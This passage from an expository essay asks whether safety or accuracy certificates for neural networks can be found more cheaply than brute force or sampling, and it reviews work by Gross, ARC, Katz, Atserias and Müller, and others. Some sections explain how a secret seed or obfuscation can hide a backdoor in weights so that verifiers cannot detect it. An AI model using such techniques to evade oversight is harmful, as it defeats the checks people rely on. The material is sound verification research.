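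Brute force fits this description well, because the runs on different inputs are independent and the only remaining step is to count the correct answers. The input to the whole computation is the list of the network's parameters. A checker could therefore confirm the exact accuracy over all inputs with little more work than reading the network. The hand-written proofs for small transformers fall far short of this ideal.

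An "efficient" prover can still have a large overhead, and it has to carry out the original computation as well, so f is always greater than B. Such a certificate therefore never saves time overall if there is only one checker. If proving takes 1,000 times as long as running, a proof for one of the networks that pick the largest of four numbers would take 17 to 25 hours. It would save each checker about a minute, so it would need more than 1,000 independent checkers to save time overall.

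Cryptographic proofs are a useful test of the idea that a short, quickly checked certificate is evidence of understanding. Gross told Filan that finding proofs of a reasonable size requires understanding the network. That may hold for ordinary mathematical proofs, but cryptographic ones are an exception, since the prover can treat the network as a black box. Finding a cryptographic proof takes more computation, however, because the prover must do all of the runs and then extra work to produce the proof, whereas understanding the network would let him skip most of the runs.

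### Brute force or sampling as the rival

For a language model, brute force over all inputs is impossible. Any certificate that someone obtains takes less computation than brute force would, so the comparison doesn't show whether the certificate was worth obtaining. The last row of the table above has a similar weakness. Nobody who wanted to know a network's accuracy would run it for six months, because a random sample would give a good estimate within seconds.

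Restricting the claim to a finite dataset, as the crosscoder proposal does, can make brute force possible again. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the network, so a developer who trained a model on a dataset once can run it over the same data with about a third of the computation. Finding and checking a certificate for this claim would have to take less computation than that. The claim also wouldn't cover any prompts outside the dataset.

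Sampling is the practical alternative to a proof, and it is hard to beat for estimating average accuracy. If a network answers m randomly chosen inputs correctly, its failure rate is below 3/m with 95% confidence, however many possible inputs there are. Sixty correct answers out of sixty therefore support a claim of 95% accuracy. For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, 60 runs take about 4 million operations in an efficient program. The cubic proof guarantees about the same accuracy but takes 34 million operations to check, so sampling needs less computation even without counting the work of finding the proof.

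Testing 480 inputs takes about as much computation as checking the proof. If all of them passed, the accuracy would be above 99.4% with 95% confidence. Allowing only a one-in-a-million chance of error would lower that bound to 97.1%, which is still tighter than the proven 95.3%. Sampling can easily make the statistical uncertainty negligible, but it does not determine which inputs fail.

Sampling takes many runs when failures have to be very rare. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below q takes about 3/q runs, so a limit of one in a billion takes about three billion. If there are N possible inputs, showing by sampling that none of them fails would take about 3N random runs, three times as many as testing every input once. The break-even condition against sampling is F + nK < 3nr/q, which a certificate is most likely to meet when q is tiny. If an adversary chooses the inputs, the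 failure rate on random inputs may not matter, and sampling offers no protection.

Filan said in the interview that someone who fears rare disasters cares little about average accuracy. Gross answered that his proofs work case by case, so a user can give dangerous cases more weight without changing the method, but he warned that the bounds might then get much worse.

The cubic proof has an advantage over sampling for someone who needs certainty about every input. It leaves about 790,000 inputs unproven, and running the network on those takes about a twentieth as much computation as full brute force. That reduction is too small to offset the extra computation needed if the input were one number longer.

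Gross does not expect useful proofs about language models in the form companies deploy, except proofs that amount to running the model on a dataset and merging a few nearly identical cases, such as the same word with and without a capital letter. He sees better prospects if developers are willing to change a model to make proofs about it easier.

Gross is also open to using sampling inside a certificate. Filan suggested computing a few randomly chosen entries of a large matrix product, rather than all of them, to show that the leftover errors in a network stay small. Gross called this a great approach, though he had not worked out the details. The result would no longer be a proof, but the finder would only have to explain the parts of the network that have structure. ARC goes further and requires its own estimates to match the accuracy of sampling rather than that of brute force.

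## Why a short certificate can be infeasible to find

For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, a certificate with one 32-bit number per parameter has 8,320 × 32 = 266,240 bits. Trying all 2²⁶⁶²⁴⁰ possible certificates would take far longer than running the network on all 2²⁴ possible inputs, but a search can stop at the first certificate that works.

Suppose that, in the ideal case, checking one candidate certificate takes only as long as running the network once. Brute force then takes as long as checking 2²⁴ candidates, so trying certificates at random is faster only if more than about one in 2²⁴ works. This requires the part of the certificate that has to be right to be shorter than about 24 bits, the length of a single input.

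But the number of candidates doesn't prove that every search is slow. The network's own parameters also take up 266,240 bits, and training finds values that give 99.92% accuracy after trying a tiny fraction of the possibilities, because each step measures which small changes reduce the error. A checker that returns a bound could guide a search for certificates in the same way, since a slightly better certificate gives a slightly higher bound. A checker that only accepts or rejects doesn't show whether a rejected candidate was close.

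### Levin's universal search

Universal search, an algorithm Leonid Levin published in 1973, needs no such guidance and works on any problem whose solutions are quick to check. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter programs a larger share of the time, and checks whatever they output. If some program of ℓ bits finds a solution in t steps, universal search finds one in roughly 2^ℓ × t steps. Since 2^ℓ is a constant for any fixed program, universal search is slower than that program by at most a constant factor, plus some time for checking, as Trevisan (2010) explains in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*.

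If some program can efficiently turn a network's weights into a certificate, universal search can too, even if nobody has written that program.

The constant factor in universal search can be too large for practical use. Trevisan points out that the method may be extremely slow on problems that a ten-byte program solves quickly. Ten bytes are 80 bits, which gives a factor of 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴. For the largest of four numbers, checking the cubic proof takes 2²⁵ operations, and an efficient brute-force program takes about 2⁴⁰. Even if a program could find such a proof in the time of one check, universal search would beat brute force only if that program were shorter than 15 bits. For 20 numbers the limit rises to about 119 bits, but at that length universal search takes as long as brute force, which is itself infeasible.

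Trevisan also shows why a better design of universal search is unlikely to help. Every solvable problem has a program that just prints a stored solution. This program is about as long as the solution and runs almost instantly. If the slowdown of universal search grew only polynomially with program length, the search would reach that program quickly, and every problem with quickly checkable solutions would be quick to solve, which hardly any theorist believes. The program that prints a 266,240-bit certificate is at least that long unless the certificate can be compressed, so in the worst case universal search amounts to blind enumeration. Trevisan describes a variant by Marcus Hutter that is at most five times slower than any provably correct program, but its start-up time is exponential in the length of that program and of its correctness proof.

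In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous. Human brains evolved for "jumping in trees", yet people prove hard theorems, so he suspects that people have an efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. He admits this is just a feeling. He also notes that every bit a programming language wastes doubles the search time, and that shorter proofs may be much harder to find than longer ones.

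In *Towards Practical Universal Search*, Schaul and Schmidhuber write that the slowdown has limited the method's use. They reduce it by giving short codes to a few powerful instructions suited to the problem. The work of discovering those instructions should count toward the cost of finding a certificate.

### Claims without any short certificate

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short certificate, and coNP is the class where every "no" has one. Both the certificate's length and the time needed to check it must be polynomial, meaning at most a fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. A problem is NP-hard if polynomial-time programs can translate every problem in NP into it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most theorists believe that P differs from NP and that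 NP differs from coNP, but nobody has proved either.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a network has a failing input is NP-complete. Their networks consist of ReLU neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero, as in the modular-addition networks. The problem is in NP because a failing input is a certificate. To show that it is NP-hard, they translate 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true (1) and false (0) for the variables makes every clause true.

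For each clause, the network computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of the clause's three terms, and "not c" has the value 1 − c. If all three terms are 0, y is 0. If one or more of them are 1, y is exactly 1. The network then adds up the y values, and the total equals the number of clauses only if the input satisfies the whole formula. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the total can get that high could solve 3-SAT quickly.

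Because the network's inputs are real numbers, the proof also has to exclude values such as ½, which would make every clause look true. The condition printed in the paper allows ½, but it can easily be replaced with the requirement that x − max(0, 2x − 1) equal zero. For x between 0 and 1, this holds only at x = 0 and x = 1.

A safety certificate proves the opposite claim, that no input makes the network fail. In this construction, that claim is true exactly when the formula has no solution. If a fast, sound checker accepted a polynomial-length certificate for every true claim of this kind, every unsolvable formula would also have such a certificate, and NP would equal coNP. So if NP and coNP differ, then for any fast, sound checker, some networks that never fail have no short certificate. The cases where a short certificate exists need a separate argument.

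### Short proofs that are hard to find

Resolution is a simple proof system for showing that a formula has no solution. Its main rule takes two clauses, "A or x" and "B or not x", and infers "A or B". For example, "x or y" and "x or not y" give "x". If the formula also contains "not x or y" and "not x or not y", those two clauses give "not x", which contradicts "x". A checker confirms the steps one at a time, so checking is fast if the proof is short. Most modern solvers for such formulas use resolution.

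Atserias and Müller (2019), in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, prove that finding a short resolution proof is NP-hard even if the proof found may be polynomially longer than the shortest one. They give a fast translation from any 3-SAT formula φ to another formula ψ of size m. If φ has a solution, ψ has a resolution proof with fewer than m^c steps, and if φ has none, every resolution proof for ψ has more than 2^(m^(1/d)) steps. The constant c can be arbitrarily close to 1, and d to 2. For example, with c = 1, d = 2 and m = 10,000, the shortest proof has at most about 10,000 steps if φ has a solution and more than 2¹⁰⁰ if it doesn't.

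A program that always found short proofs quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT. A user would run it on ψ for a limited time and, if it found a proof, conclude that φ has a solution.

Roughly, ψ states that φ has a short resolution proof of unsolvability. If φ has a solution, ψ is false, and anyone who knows the solution can show this by going through the supposed proof line by line. The solution makes every line true, but the last line has to be a contradiction, which nothing makes true. This argument is easy to write down for someone who has the solution, but finding it without the solution is an NP-hard search, even though the finished proof that ψ is false is short and easy to check.

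The difficulty persists in more powerful proof systems. Extended Frege, for example, is a much stronger system that lets a proof introduce abbreviations. Atserias and Müller recount a result by Krajíček and Pudlák that no efficient program finds near-shortest proofs in Extended Frege if RSA encryption is secure. Searching is easier in tree-like resolution, a weaker system in which a proof must derive an intermediate result again each time it uses that result. A known method finds tree-like proofs in only slightly more than polynomial time in the length of the shortest one, but the shortest proofs can be much longer than in stronger systems.

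NP-hardness doesn't determine whether a certificate saves computation, because brute force also takes exponential time. For a 3-SAT formula with n variables, brute force tries 2ⁿ assignments. Atserias and Müller cite an algorithm that finds a resolution proof, when a reasonably short one exists, in a time whose exponent grows only a little faster than √n. For large n, this is much faster than brute force but still far too slow to run. The inequality F + K < N × r can therefore hold for a certificate that is infeasible to find.

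### A certificate hidden in the weights

The theorems about NP-hardness concern the worst case, and hard cases might be rare. Cryptography can produce them on purpose. Let h be a one-way function, which is quick to compute but infeasible to invert. In Trevisan's definition, any efficient program's chance of inverting h on a random input eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other fraction 1/nᵏ as the input length n grows. Suppose also that h never gives the same output for two different inputs.

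A developer picks a secret 256-bit seed s that ends in 0 but is otherwise random, and computes y = h(s). He stores y in the weights of a network that takes a 256-bit input x and computes h(x). The network fails only if h(x) = y and x ends in 1. ReLU neurons can compute h and check both conditions because they can simulate any logic circuit.

This network never fails, because h maps only s to y, and s ends in 0. The seed s is therefore a 32-byte certificate. A checker computes h(s) and confirms that the result equals y and that the last bit of s is 0. The developer already has s, but anyone else has to recover it from y, which means breaking the function that generated the weights.

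No efficient program can regularly find certificates for the safe networks, whatever form the certificates take. Suppose h also hides the last bit of its input, which cryptographers know how to arrange, and another developer follows the same recipe with a seed that ends in 1. His network fails on exactly one of its 2²⁵⁶ inputs, and nobody with realistic computing power can tell from the weights which kind of network it is. An efficient program that regularly found certificates for the safe kind could tell the two apart, because a sound checker accepts no certificate for the unsafe kind. This argument assumes that one-way functions exist, which is unproven, but most of modern encryption relies on the same assumption.

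Obfuscation extends the method from one special design to networks in general. An obfuscator rewrites a program to make its workings hard to understand without changing its behavior. Under the standard definition of indistinguishability obfuscation, if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient observer can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Most cryptographers believe such obfuscation is possible, according to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*.

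A developer who has a certificate for an ordinary network could obfuscate the network and still have a certificate for the result, made up of the original network, the original certificate and the random bits that the obfuscator used. The checker would repeat the obfuscation and confirm that it gives the same weights. If the network's inputs are long enough to hide a secret, outsiders would have no efficient way to find any certificate that the network never fails. As before, this is because the obfuscated network would look just like an obfuscated copy that fails on one secret input.

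The argument doesn't apply to a loose bound on accuracy, because a small sample is enough to distinguish a network that is wrong on more than 5% of its inputs from one that is right on 99.9%. Obfuscation might still make proofs of accuracy hard to find, but showing this would take a different argument.

ARC concludes that if somebody could obfuscate a model's weights in this way, analyzing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, and it proposes watching the training process instead. It also observes that a short program and a random seed are enough to describe AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The program needs only the rules of the games and the learning algorithm. That seed is much less useful than the one in the planted network. Anyone checking that it leads to the given weights would have to repeat the training, and would still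 know nothing about how the network behaves in positions that nobody has tried.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) nevertheless expects that surprising behavior always has some explanation in a network's structure. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this expectation into a mathematical conjecture. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

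The conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has the property P(C) if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there exists a polynomial-time program V that reads a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

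- for every C that has the property P(C), there exists a π of length polynomial in the size of C with V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

P(C) is an outrageous coincidence because all 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros must give outputs that don't. If the circuit behaved randomly, each of these inputs would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros, so the probability that none does would be about e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 10, there are about a million such inputs, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance, and the probability that none does is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the n zeros into n ones.

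The conjecture is only that for every circuit C there exists advice π, and neither of its conditions includes a program that produces π or a limit on how long such a program may take. ARC believes that advice only slightly longer than the circuit's description would probably be enough, so it would be about as compact as a model-sized certificate. But the conjecture could be true even if nobody can find the advice for the circuits that matter.

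The advice is also weaker than a certificate, because V may accept some circuits that don't have the property, as long as it rejects 99% of random ones. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. ARC shows this by turning any logic circuit D into a reversible one. The new circuit takes three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It leaves x and y unchanged and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. If z starts as all zeros, it stays that way only when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has the property exactly when D is unsatisfiable, meaning that D never outputs 1 (ARC's footnote has "satisfiable", evidently a slip).

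The two planted networks show how much this weakening matters. If D is the logic of the first network, with an output of 1 for failure, the resulting reversible circuit has the property, so advice for it exists if the conjecture is true. That advice might be very easy to find, because the circuit passes two thirds of its bits through unchanged. A random circuit almost never does this, so V could accept the circuit for that reason alone. But V would then also accept the circuit made from the second network, which has a failing input. Such advice is easy to find because it doesn't establish whether a network has a failing input, and a sound certificate for the first network remains as hard to find as before.

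The conjecture is disputed. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* leans toward thinking it is false but expects a disproof to be very hard. If NP equaled coNP, every circuit with the property would have an exact certificate, and the conjecture would be true. A disproof would therefore also prove that NP differs from coNP, and hence that P differs from NP. The post also shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version in which V makes errors on an arbitrarily small share of the random circuits that lack the property, though V's running time may grow exponentially as that share shrinks.

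### Finding the part of a network that matters

Researchers who explain networks by hand often begin by looking for a circuit in another sense, a small set of neurons responsible for some behavior. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) work out how hard this search is for multi-layer perceptrons, networks made only of fully connected layers, which also occur inside transformers.

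The basic problem that Adolfi and colleagues study is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input. Checking a proposed circuit takes one run of the circuit and one of the network, but finding such a circuit is NP-complete. A layer of 512 neurons, the size of the one Yip and colleagues analyzed in a modular-addition network, has about 4 × 10³⁵ subsets of 20 neurons. Adolfi and colleagues find that the problem stays hard when the network has few layers. They also find that, given standard assumptions, efficient programs can't find even approximately minimal circuits under any of the five notions of approximation they consider.

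A circuit that reproduces one output is of little use to someone who wants a guarantee over all inputs. If the circuit must match the network on every input, the problem moves up to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which covers questions of the form "is there an a such that for every b ...?". Checking a proposed circuit also becomes hard, because it requires showing that the circuit and the network agree on every input. Testing even one candidate during the search may therefore be infeasible.

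Relaxing the requirements can make the search easy. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that reproduces the output on a given input and contains at least one known neuron whose removal changes that output. It may also contain any number of superfluous neurons. One way to find such a circuit is to put the neurons in a fixed order and imagine deleting them one after another. The full network gives the right output and the empty one presumably doesn't, so at some point deleting a neuron changes the output. Binary search can locate one such neuron among a thousand in about ten runs.

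Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. A well-known algorithm by Conmy and colleagues goes through a network's components one at a time and removes each one whose removal has little effect on the output. It runs in polynomial time, so it probably can't solve the hard versions of the problem in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These circuits can look convincing on the inputs used to find them but fail on others. That isn't enough for a certificate, because the proof also has to cover inputs nobody ran.

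### Trained networks are not worst cases

These results may not apply to ordinary trained networks, because nobody chose their parameters to make them hard to analyze. NP-hardness means only that, if P differs from NP, no efficient method works on every network. The formulas that Atserias and Müller construct, and networks with a secret seed in their weights, may have little in common with ordinary trained networks.

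Good evidence supports this reply. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues examined have 300 ReLU neurons each, and every neuron is either on or off, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations to consider. Their solver proved the "clear of conflict" property for all 42 networks concerned. On average, it took about 11 minutes per network and split the problem into cases only about 1,240 times. But on a different property, it ran out of time on 4 of 45 networks with the same architecture. The proofs by Gross and colleagues for small transformers also show that training sometimes leaves structure that people can find and use.

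Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks might have internal structure that makes the general problems easier, but say the evidence so far is against it. They cite experiments in which methods for finding circuits gave conflicting results or returned circuits that didn't reproduce the network's behavior. That evidence is fairly weak, since it may only show that current methods are poor.

A problem can also be hard when no adversary chose the instance. The 240-digit number that took 953 core-years to factor was the product of two random primes. To prove that certificates for trained networks are usually easy to find, researchers would need to know what kinds of structure training produces and how often. Nobody has a description of trained networks that precise, so for now researchers have to measure the computation needed to find a certificate case by case, and the measurements come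 mostly from very small networks.

The reply also fails where a safety certificate would be most valuable. An adversarial developer can use the cryptographic constructions above to hide a backdoor. Training may have a similar effect without anyone intending it. ARC warns that gradient descent, the standard training method, has heavily optimized a model's parameters to look good to people, "and quite possibly to fool us". If so, trained models are not a neutral sample of networks, and their remaining failures will tend to be ones that available methods of analysis miss.

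Unlike everyone else, the developer of a planted network knows how its weights came about. The developer of an ordinary trained network could also record how its weights changed at every step of training. But the record would help only if someone could learn from it why the network works, and a log of billions of small adjustments may be no easier to interpret than the finished weights.

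## Whether an explanation can be learned for about the price of training

ARC hopes that a program can learn an explanation of why a network works as the network trains, using about as much compute as the training itself. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable. A second program, rather than a person, would use it to estimate quantities such as how often the network fails.

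These explanations support estimates, not proofs, so they are not certificates. But searching for them is similar to searching for certificates, because there are far too many model-sized candidates to try one by one. A proof also requires more than an estimate, so if these explanations turn out to take too much compute to find, certificates of the same scope probably will too.

### Searching for the network and its explanation together

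The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the argument that learning an explanation takes about as much compute as training the model. It assumes that researchers will define explanations formally and write a program that verifies them. Finding an explanation then becomes a well-posed search, in which a program proposes candidates and measures how good each one is. The search may still be hard, but researchers can apply the same methods that training uses to find weights.

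GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and one simple fact about its behavior is that the words "happy" and "smile" are correlated. The next premise is that an explanation of this fact needs at most 175 billion parameters. If somebody had found GPT-3 by trying parameter settings at random, finding the explanation the same way would take no more tries, because there are no more candidates. The searcher can find the network first and the explanation afterwards, so the two search times add instead of multiplying. If checking a candidate explanation takes no longer than testing a candidate network, the whole search takes at most about twice as long as the search for the network.

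Nobody trains networks by blind search, so ARC turns to local search, in which a program tries small random changes to the network and keeps one that improves it. Suppose about one in a million tries yields a good change. A million is about 2²⁰, so choosing the change takes about 20 bits. The program must then update the explanation too. If the update also takes 20 bits, the program needs another million tries, which doubles the computation for that step. If it takes 30 bits, the program needs about a billion tries, and the step takes about a thousand times as much computation. The update therefore has to be no larger than the change to the network at every step, starting from the random initial weights, and limiting the size of the finished explanation is not enough to ensure this.

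Gradient descent, the method developers use, is harder to analyze. ARC says only that if the argument works for local search, it very plausibly works for gradient descent. This is the least supported part of the argument. Gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters at once, so the search for an explanation could keep pace only if the verifier scored candidates instead of just accepting or rejecting them.

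### Gliders in the Game of Life

ARC itself gives a counterexample to the premise that explanations are no larger than what they explain. John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. ARC estimates that these rules can be written in about 200 bits.

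Some patterns behave like objects. A glider is a group of five living cells that regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Suppose an observer notices that when one cell comes to life, another cell 25 places away on the diagonal often does so 100 steps later. The rules don't directly link cells that far apart, but gliders explain the correlation.

A glider is small, but other regularities might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. Describing that pattern takes 250 bits, while the rules take only 200. An exhaustive search through all such patterns would have 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times as many candidates as a search through all 200-bit rules. Since patterns can be any size, this ratio has no upper limit.

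ARC fixes this by comparing the computation used by the search with the computation needed to run the model as well as to find it. Gliders can cause a noticeable correlation only if the grid is big enough for them to appear by chance. If each cell starts out alive with probability ½, a given 5-by-5 patch contains a lone glider with an empty border about once in two million cases (16 of the 2²⁵ possible patches). A program that generates random patches and follows each for four steps would find a glider after about two million tries. At roughly 200 cell updates per try, this takes as much computation as running a grid of two million cells for 200 steps, and a grid that size is about big enough for one such glider to appear by chance.

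The repaired conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it. ARC considers this plausible and knows of no clear counterexample, but has not proved it. The glider is a favorable case because it matters only if it appears often. A network with a secret seed planted in its weights is a less favorable case, since running it on random inputs would never reveal the seed. But a program that watched the developer build the network could copy the seed. The conjecture therefore looks much more plausible for a search that runs alongside training than for one that begins with the finished weights.

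### Which facts to explain

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and then published a series of objections to its plans, which ARC presented on its blog. His main worry is how the search should allocate its limited computation. Some facts have no explanation inside the network. For example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and a search should accept this as given. But a search that accepts too much could also accept as given that the network behaves well whenever it is asked to. The explanation would then be useless for predicting whether the network will keep behaving well.

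A deeper search can have the opposite problem. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but no theory that connects the two. By most measures, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A search that rewards good explanations might therefore look for Newton's physics, which the network never learned. The compute this takes is unrelated to the compute used in training and could be arbitrarily larger. The search might also run out of compute before it reaches the facts that matter for safety.

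Matolcsi calls the problem of how to direct this effort "capacity allocation", and he wrote that nobody at ARC knew how to solve it. Limiting the search to what the network understands would help, but he doubts that anyone can say precisely what that is. ARC had also considered adding a program that detects catastrophic outputs and working backwards from its results to the relevant parts of the network. According to Matolcsi, ARC had no plan for working backwards.

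A reply from 2026 changes the plan considerably. It is evidently by Paul Christiano, since its author has just come back to ARC and *Returning to ARC* (2026) announces Christiano's return as executive director. He separates computation from data. If two chess programs play each other, everything that happens follows from the programs and the rules, and ARC now wants to explain all of it. For example, if a program is predicted to be 96.2% less likely to win after losing its queen, a good explanation should give this figure more accurately than playing a number of games would. ARC would still take as given only facts about outside data, such as which name follows "Barack".

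In the reply, the search also no longer has to choose what to explain. A network with a trillion parameters would get a single explanation with about a trillion parameters, learned during training, that captures all the structure training has created. Christiano writes the estimator as G_m(X | π), where X is the quantity being estimated, π is the explanation and m is a computation budget. The many details of the network's behavior that have no structure behind them are left out of π, and G calculates more of them directly as m increases.

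One explanation can't answer every question, because somebody can choose a question whose answer is strange by luck. Picking the strangest of a million details takes about 20 bits, and Christiano expects that answering a question about that detail may take about 20 more bits of advice. In general, a question of n bits may need another n bits of advice. A question about how often the network sets off a detector with a billion 16-bit parameters might therefore need 16 billion extra bits. Somebody would still have to find those bits, although they would add just a thousandth to the size of a trillion-parameter explanation at the same precision.

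This deals with the example of the apples and the Moon, since an explanation that covers only what training put into the network doesn't need to include Newton's physics. But it assumes that a trillion parameters are enough and that a program can learn them during training, which is most of what Matolcsi doubts. Christiano concedes that the changes make the plan look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps.

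With real data, a smaller version of the allocation problem also remains: deciding which facts about the data to take as given. Christiano wants these facts to be as simple as possible. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes only a few parameters to record. The claim that a particular network always behaves well is about as complicated as the network, so a preference for simple facts should exclude it. He has not tested this and leaves it for later work.

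### The matching sampling principle

ARC measures its estimates against sampling, and the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* turns this standard into a conjecture. Averaging a network's output over 1/ε² random inputs gives an estimate whose expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. For ε = 0.01, this takes 10,000 runs. According to the matching sampling principle, every network architecture has an estimator G, and every setting θ of its parameters has an explanation π at most a constant factor larger than θ, such that for every ε:

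- G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network;
- the squared error of G is no larger than that of sampling;
- G is mechanistic.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, it means that G may not assume untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, but G runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator has to return 100/2ⁿ, because it corrects the estimate for those 100 inputs and keeps the explanation's estimate of 0 for the rest. If the network does output 1 on every input, the explanation has to include the reason.

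ARC gives an example of how an estimator with this handicap could keep up with sampling. A logic circuit with 100 input bits appears to output 1 half of the time but actually does so 49% of the time. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is that only the first ten bits affect the output, and that by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. Given an explanation that the other 90 bits don't matter, G can try all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer with about a tenth of the runs.

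The saving could be far larger for rare failures. Suppose a network fails only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to observe a failure. If the three conditions are known, an estimator can measure the probability of each one separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results without observing a failure.

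The principle as stated above has a loophole, because π could contain the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the input into a context c and a remainder x. G has to estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c, using the same π for every c. An explanation about as large as the network is too small to list the answers for all possible contexts.

This version, like ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, is still only a claim that an explanation exists. A second version, which ARC calls "train and explain", also limits the time needed to find it. For every training program T that turns a random seed into a network, there should be an explaining program E that turns the same seed into an explanation, in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. ARC describes the extra compute as 100% of training if finding the explanation takes as long as finding the parameters. But the formal statement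 allows any constant, so finding the explanation could take, for example, 100 times as long as training the network.

Even if learning an explanation takes only as much compute as training the network, that is a lot compared with sampling. With the compute used to train Llama 2, a developer could run the model on about six trillion tokens, three times its training data, or six billion inputs of 1,000 tokens each. If it passed on all of them, its failure rate on such inputs would be below one in two billion with 95% confidence. If an estimator using the explanation did only as well as sampling, the compute spent on learning the explanation would be wasted. ARC expects a good estimator to do much better than sampling on trained networks because they have so much structure, but the principle doesn't include that expectation.

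### Why an explanation needs a trustworthy finder

A sound checker rejects bad certificates, so nobody has to trust whoever found a certificate. The matching sampling principle doesn't require G to detect false explanations, so it may give a wrong estimate when an explanation is false. In the "train and explain" version, the guarantee covers only the average error over random training seeds and random contexts.

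ARC defends this choice with an example. Suppose a training program tries many random parameter settings and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. A program with access to the selection process can record in the explanation that the network is an outlier, but it can't give a short proof, because the unusual average is an accident with no structure behind it. G has to use the explanation without verifying it. If G had to verify it, ARC would multiply the time it allows G by the number of parameters.

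Giving up verification also removes a premise of the original search argument, which relied on a verifier to check whether each candidate was good. Without a verifier, E has to be designed to produce good explanations, and researchers have to prove that it does. An outside inspector who receives only the weights and the explanation would also have to trust the developer's account of the training.

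### Results for random networks

The strongest evidence for the principle comes from untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Its method estimates each network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any inputs.

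Their method, cumulant propagation, starts with summary statistics of the inputs, called cumulants, and calculates how each layer changes them. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution. The calculation is short for a single neuron. If the input to a ReLU neuron has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, the neuron's average output is exactly 1/√π, or about 0.564. Sampling 10,000 inputs would estimate this average with a typical error of 0.008.

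In later layers, the values no longer follow a normal distribution exactly, so the method has to approximate their distribution. Tracking higher-order cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation. In a network of width 256, a full table of third-order cumulants has 256³ entries, nearly 17 million. Wu and colleagues store such tables in factorized form, which saves a factor of about the width.

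For a fixed number of layers, this version provably needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and applies only when the required error is small enough. The result is an average over random weights, so the method can do worse on particular networks.

The experiments use ReLU networks of width 256. With two hidden layers, the method's squared error is about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for the same amount of computation, and with four it is 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the method does worse than sampling once it tracks fourth-order cumulants. According to the theory, it would do better than sampling again on wider networks, but nobody knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit. These comparisons measure computation in FLOP, but most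 of the current code's running time goes to minor operations that hardly affect the FLOP count.

The method also does well on rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value inside a network with four hidden layers exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, the typical error was less than 30% of the probability. A sample of 5,695 inputs would almost always contain no such event. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability fell to nearly one in 57 million.

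None of this tests whether a program can find an explanation. Random weights have no learned structure to explain, so π is empty and E has nothing to do. In an experiment that comes closer, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, guiding the training with their estimates instead of samples. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the guarantees may stop applying once the smaller network is partly trained and its weights are no longer random.

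### Recording structure as training creates it

For trained networks, ARC wants to monitor training, detect each piece of structure as it enters the weights, and convert it into advice for the estimator. For example, if the network learns a new rule of thumb for the board game Go, the explanation should gain the same rule. Developers could then estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure and train the network to reduce that probability. ARC also plans to deal with obfuscation by monitoring the whole training process.

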